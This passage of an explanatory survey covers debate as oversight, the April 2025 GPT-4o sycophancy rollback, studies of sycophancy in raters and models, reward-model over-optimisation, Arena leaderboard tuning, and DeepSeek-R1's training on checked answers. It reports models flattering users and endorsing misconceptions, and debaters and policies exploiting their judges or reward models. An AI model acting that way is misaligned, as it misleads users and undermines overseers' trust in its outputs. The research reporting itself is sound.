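In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with human judges who read the arguments but could not consult the sources.

Carro and colleagues ran the larger set of human experiments, with 507 judges in all. Besides the single adviser, they tested debates in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general subject, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

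| What the judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, one judge deciding | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, judges voting | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debates are statistically significant, but accuracy is still modest. A single judge who had read a debate was wrong 42% of the time. The voting figures come from regrouping judges who had already taken part. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

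Keeping only verdicts in which judges stated at least 85 out of 100 confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded almost three-quarters of the verdicts. This filter may fail against a model trained on raters' approval. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people were fully confident in more of the wrong answers after the model was trained than before.

Replacing human judges with weaker models would make debate much cheaper, but the results are inconsistent. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

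Researchers have also begun to train models on the outcome of debates. In work that Carro and colleagues review, reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment they cite, there was less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the model. In all four games, the supervisor succeeded less often as the model grew stronger.

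## Ratings from ordinary users: the GPT-4o update and the Arena leaderboard

Paid raters work from instructions, and a developer can retrain or replace those who misread them, but ordinary chatbot users have no instructions and judge by whatever matters to them at that moment. Their ratings are still attractive for training because they cost almost nothing and concern real requests. In April 2025, OpenAI and Meta both ran into trouble with user ratings, OpenAI over an update to ChatGPT and Meta over a model it had entered on Arena, a public leaderboard based on visitors' votes.

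### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing a new version of the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

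Such behaviour is usually called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) uses the word for cases where a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways, such as praising poor work or giving up a correct answer when a user objects.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the company trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight. These rewards cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including changes to memory, fresher data and an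 added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward and 2 points lower on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the user ratings have 0.4 times the weight of the main reward, the honest answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. At 0.6 times the weight, it scores 0.2 points lower. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and the drift penalty is $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model would give the honest answer 88% of the time at the lower weight and 12% at the higher one. These numbers are invented, since neither account gives the real rewards or weights.

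Before the launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no test for it in the launch process. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

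The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it used some of the same information. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures it takes from such tests. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and also do better in the test.

OpenAI has direct knowledge of what it changed, what its tests found and why it launched the update, but it is less certain about what caused the sycophancy. In what it calls an "early assessment", it says it believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have tested the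 explanation. Thumbs ratings were also not entirely new, since OpenAI was already using such ratings to teach its models, according to its first account.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training. In the documentation for GPT-5, the model that followed, OpenAI claims significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy".

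### Agreement and truth in human labels

Sharma and colleagues had already looked for the same tendency in paid raters' labels. They used 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using only those features predicted the raters' choices correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

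Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its Claude 2 assistant. In each prompt, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates how much the model rewarded agreement, because the bare correction gave no explanation and reward models tend to give fuller answers higher scores. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

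Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of the same kind. They mostly preferred the helpful correction to the answer that agreed with the misconception, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The test was hard because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Unlike many ChatGPT users who click thumbs-down on a correction, the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

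In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, since a model should agree with a user who is right. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets: Anthropic's comparisons, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers. The gap in the table is the share of pairs where the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share where it was less agreeable.

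| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Arena votes | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. This fits Community Alignment better than Arena, whose voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 14.2 points when the user made a valid factual claim and by 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Training can also magnify a weak preference. Excluding ties, Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. A policy trained on such labels with $\beta = 0.1$ would give the more agreeable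 answer about 97% of the time if the answers differed in nothing else. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the labels, so it is still unknown how much of the preference would survive alongside everything else raters care about.

Using a model as judge does not necessarily remove the problem. The same team picked 20 admirable values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write grading instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. For each value, the researchers trained one small Llama model with instructions that emphasised it and another with instructions that emphasised its opposite. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second, and it was higher in the first group for every value.

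### When sycophancy appears in training

Most sycophancy may arise before a model is trained on preference labels. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often the models gave up correct answers under pressure, repeated users' opinions on politics and philosophy, and affirmed people who asked for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

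This fits what Sharma and colleagues had seen in Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy increased during it. The researchers argued that training would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly opposed it.

Yang and colleagues found the largest late increase in agreement with users' opinions after preference training. OLMo 3 agreed with users 81.8% of the time after that stage and 93.5% of the time in its final version, which had also gone through RLVR. Tülu 3 went through RLVR too, but its score rose by only 1.5 points. One model is too little evidence to blame RLVR for the increase, but it suggests that RLVR does not automatically remove habits that its grading does not cover.

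The findings apply less directly to GPT-4o. The developers of these open models used DPO or a similar method on fixed sets of comparisons, whereas OpenAI added a reward based on its users' reactions. The effect of preference training can be small or large, depending on whose preferences it uses and how strongly it optimizes for them.

### Deployed models

Users still have reason to reward sycophantic models. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 widely used models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had said yes. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

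In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants nevertheless rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. A thumbs-up rating would have reflected their satisfaction but not the effect on their judgement.

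Models now differ greatly in how often they agree with users without good reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus. Someone else's profile had little effect. The profiles were synthetic and the messages deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but the effect of the user's profile makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible.

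Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models had an average sycophancy score of 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.83 in generation 2.5 and 1.48 in generation 3.0. Comparing such scores between studies is risky. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's message is a question rather than an assertion. It also cites a concern that many studies rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against people's perception of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their automated judge against human verdicts, and the two agreed on about 92% of 398 examples.

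### Over-optimisation

In the GPT-4o case, the ratings may have favored worse responses. But training can go wrong even when the ratings are perfect, because the reward model only approximates them. Measuring the effect of this error with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a separate reward model instead of people to provide the ratings.

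The researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher score, so the labels contained no random errors. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Next, they trained a policy against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and used the gold model to score the results without influencing training. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

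The proxy and gold scores can diverge on a single question. Gao and colleagues asked a model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times and kept the answer with the highest proxy score. From 10 attempts, that answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 attempts, it was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 attempts, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for individual questions are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many of them.

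For reinforcement learning, the average gold score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $R$ is the improvement in gold score over the starting model, in units of the gold score's standard deviation. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and measures how far training has moved the model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much improvement each unit of distance would bring if the proxy stayed equally useful, and $\beta$ sets how quickly its usefulness fades. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty. The logarithm is natural, and the formula breaks down very close to $d = 0$, where it gives an infinite slope.

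The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

For example, the invented values $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$ give $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and a best possible improvement of $0.2 \times 4.48 \approx 0.90$ standard deviations.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Improvement in gold score |
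|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 0.67 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −0.87 |

A KL divergence of 20 is a modest change per token. Over an answer of 200 tokens it comes to 0.1 per token, so the trained policy makes each token of its own answers about 10% more likely, on average, than the starting model did. The curve always returns to zero at $e$ times the distance of the peak. Past that point, the policy is worse than it was before reinforcement learning, even though the proxy's score has kept rising.

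Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves cause the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A policy that raises the score will be choosing partly for quality and partly for luck, and the share of the rise that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, half the gain in the proxy's score is a real gain in quality, so quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality that they observed mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

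Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so their peaks were later and higher. In the example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 35 and raises the improvement from 0.90 to 1.07. More labels also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Training on the same labels four times made no difference, whereas using four times as many distinct labels helped substantially. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from training, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

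A drift penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. It only stopped the policy from going further, as ending the run early would have done, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings. Collecting new labels could help more. If the team in the example does this and refits the proxy when the policy is halfway to the peak, the formula predicts two improvements of 0.76 each instead of one of 0.90. This prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

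The curve also applies to methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the distance a policy moves and the amount of preference data as separate budgets.

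In all this work, the stand-in for human judgement is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want. Even a reward model that correctly predicted every thumbs-up and thumbs-down would give flattering answers higher scores wherever users preferred them.

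### Arena's votes and scores

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website that collects users' comparisons of AI models. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a favourite company, though an experienced visitor may recognise a model by its style.

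Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a single score for each model across all prompts, then ranks the models by score. The scale is like the Elo ratings of the Go programs, so a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 50-point lead wins about 57%.

Because voters are influenced by length and formatting, Arena also calculates scores that adjust for style. It adds measurable differences between the two answers to the formula, such as their length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases:

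$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + b \cdot \Delta f)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, $\Delta f$ lists the differences in style, and $b$ holds the weight that voters give to each difference. The fitting procedure estimates the scores and weights together from all the votes. If a model leads by 50 points and its style accounts for 30 of them, its adjusted lead is 20 points, which means it would be expected to win 53% of votes between answers in the same style. The adjustment covers only features that a program can count, and like other corrections for length, it can remove some credit for real quality.

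### The Llama 4 variant

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Arena score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model Meta released for download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

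The two versions shared a name and a family, so the difference in rank is good evidence of how much tuning for voters can change a model's rank. It does not show whether the experimental version was better or worse at mathematics or coding. Voters preferred its answers, but a developer who chose the model by its rank would have downloaded a version that behaved differently.

### Private testing and training on votes

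*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena by Singh and colleagues, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before the Llama 4 release. It found that a handful of companies could test several variants without announcing them and withdraw scores they did not like.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. If 27 such variants each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. New votes after release would gradually correct that error, but private testing also lets a developer learn what Arena's visitors like and adapt the next variant to it, an advantage that new votes would not remove.

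Arena disputed the study, replying that any developer may submit models for testing and that a company that submits fewer than its competitors is not being treated unfairly. It also objected to several of the study's figures and simulations. Its reply addresses the complaint about access better than the one about selection, because letting everyone submit models still favours companies that can afford to build dozens of variants.

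Arena's data can also go into training. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on its votes, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues used prompts from it to train their small Llama models. Companies whose models appear on the site also receive data from it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, but these figures do not show how much of the data either company used for training.

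*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that training on such data produced relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of difficult prompts drawn from Arena. A gain of that size would raise a win rate of 20% to about 42%. The paper interprets this as overfitting to Arena rather than an improvement in general quality. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the result does not measure how real visitors would vote. The training did teach the models something about the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make, which may be useful to a developer with similar users. But a high score is weaker evidence of ability elsewhere if the model was trained on Arena's data.

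## DeepSeek-R1: training on answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the result, so developers can avoid a reward model's errors. DeepSeek used such checks to train two models that it released in January 2025. R1-Zero learned only from rewards that a program computed, while R1 also used edited examples and preference rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both models, and *Nature* published a version of the paper that September. Lambert names R1 and OpenAI's earlier o1 as the first models to use such training successfully, and says the whole industry soon made it a priority.

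### R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate good answers because it thought human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

The training problems for the R1 models included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. All had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. The science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess would have been right 12.5% to 25% of the time.

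The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward was 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The format reward encouraged the model to write its reasoning and its answer in separate, marked sections. Neither part scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek did not add a learned reward model because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining one would have taken more computing time and complicated the process.

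Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the policy made about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek estimates that this cost \$202,000 at a rental price of \$2 per GPU hour, excluding the much larger job of training the base model.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

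The responses also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. Lambert contrasts this with early RLHF, where longer answers brought only marginal gains in raters' preferences. R1-Zero's extra text included checks and second attempts, which can lead to a correct answer. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and frequent after step 8,000.

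DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that the model developed by itself, but other factors may have contributed. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The base model's training data also included a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened patterns the model had already learned from text.

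A correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a second model can work out the answer from the written reasoning. It concludes that rewarding only the answer does not ensure that the reasoning can be verified or that the answer depends on it.

### What R1 added

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek dealt with these problems in four stages, again starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

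The first stage used examples again. DeepSeek collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model followed these examples to rewrite more solutions, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for the product, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, and it acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

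DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning with checked answers, as in R1-Zero, and added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the reasoning in one language but slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek accepted the lower score because people prefer readable output.

In the third stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were the second-stage model's solutions to reasoning problems, kept only if they passed a check. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and many came from the data for an earlier DeepSeek assistant. A model added reasoning to some of these, and human annotators verified it.

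DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final stage, for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness labels came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant, and not directly from people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. To limit length bias, DeepSeek made sure the chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, while a separate safety model scored the whole response.

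Even with these precautions, DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. When it trained on the helpfulness reward for longer, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces programming rating | Following format instructions | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
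| R1 after edited examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After checked answers | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After checked answers and preference rewards | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

In the second stage, training on checked answers raised the AIME score by 15 points and the AlpacaEval win rate by less than 6. In the last stage, AIME rose by less than 2 points and AlpacaEval by more than 25. This suggests that the model learned largely different things from the two signals, although the last stage mixed them and also raised the programming rating considerably.

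The AlpacaEval gain probably overstates the improvement people would notice, because a language model judges that benchmark and a language model also supplied the preference labels. The Arena-Hard score also rose sharply, but the overlap there was even closer, because DeepSeek had collected its labels using that benchmark's own judging instructions.

R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on some difficult tests, with 88.1% compared with 78.8% on problems from a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad, and 75.8% compared with 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Making the model pleasant to use may have reduced its abilities somewhat, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

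### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

Accuracy on a single attempt can rise because a model has learned to solve new problems, or because it now solves the same problems more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR has mostly done the latter. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem with pass rate $p$, the chance of this is

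$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed ($k$) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% |
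| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model solves more when it has many attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of their mathematics models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models always did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$.

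A base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version solved. In a small check on two of these problems, the base model was already quite likely to write the trained model's solutions. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. Of 25 school-level problems where fewer than 5% of the base model's attempts were right, 24 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. On the AIME, five of six problems did, leaving out one ambiguous case. The programming results support the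 same conclusion, because it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

RLVR has trouble with problems the base model can't solve because a group of attempts that all fail gives the policy no training signal. Training on easier problems also makes the policy's output less varied, which can remove the unusual approach that a hard problem needs. Yue and colleagues sampled more randomly from the trained model to make its output as varied as the base model's, but this recovered only part of the lost performance.

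By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every $k$ tested. This shows that imitation can give a smaller model abilities it lacked. R1 learned to write those solutions partly through RLVR, but it started from a base model almost 100 times as large, so the result does not show where R1 got those abilities.

### Longer training

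Pass@1 is what matters to someone who asks a question once. Many attempts help only if something can pick out the right one, such as a test suite for a program. Judged by pass@1, RLVR is very useful even if Yue and colleagues are right. But if RLVR can never get a model to do more than its base model already does occasionally, longer training will eventually stop helping.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger scale or more training would change their result. The mathematics models had mostly trained on two fairly easy sets of problems, and one of the programming models had trained for only 832 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and began using "wait" frequently only after step 8,000, so a short run could have missed such changes. When they let the policy make 32 attempts per problem instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

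R1-Zero's scores cannot settle this because they measure accuracy on a single attempt. The base model might have reached many of the same answers in hundreds of attempts.

### Random rewards

Another finding from 2025 casts doubt on much of the evidence about RLVR. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), models in this family also improved when the rewards depended only on format or favoured wrong answers.

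The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Even the Qwen gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release.

One proposed explanation is the clipping step in GRPO. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 before clipping stopped a further increase, which is impossible. But clipping does stop a further decrease once the probability falls below 0.72. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, and clipping blocks only some of the downward pushes, so the token tends to become more likely. Training then strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which may help it solve these problems.

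Another explanation is memorization. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training on meaningless rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. On a benchmark of problems the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

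The wording of prompts can also affect the apparent gain from training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that these experiments did not all use the standard Qwen instruction to put the final answer in a box. Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to such details, so leaving the instruction out can change the score before training, from which the gain is measured.

None of these explanations is generally accepted. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the clipping bias is too small to teach a model anything, and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. The paper suggests that the prompt itself can bring out useful behaviour, which random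 updates then sometimes reinforce.

A rise in one model's score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from its reward. Researchers need to compare the rise with what random rewards produce, and repeat the test on other model families and on problems newer than the models. The same caution applies to the results of Yue and colleagues, who relied mainly on Qwen. A base model that has memorised some answers will sometimes produce them in hundreds of attempts, so its pass@k will overstate how well it reasons. This is less of a concern for their Llama results and their more recent programming problems.

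R1-Zero's improvement is harder to attribute to test questions in the training data. DeepSeek filtered the base model's training data, removing about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics test questions, though it acknowledges that reworded copies could have remained. R1-Zero also did very well on the Chinese olympiad problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended.

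### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers still disagree about what RLVR adds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one group of studies in which pass@k fell after training and another in which it rose substantially. The paper agrees with the second group and argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making the model better at simple steps, which it can then combine.

A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It would solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts and have a 0.6% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward, but problems with only one or two of these steps would produce rewards often. If training on those raises the success rate per step to 90%, the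 model will solve the ten-step problem in about 35% of attempts. Becoming more reliable at steps it could already sometimes do would therefore let the model solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that a model trained with ordinary RLVR learns nothing from problems it never solves, but argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the problems, can make some of them solvable. The paper counts an ability as new if the trained model solves problems that its base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts.

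*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as open. It compares rival explanations by intervening in a base model's output while the model works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make", which would mean that training changes the text in only a few important places. The comparison covers only one trained model.

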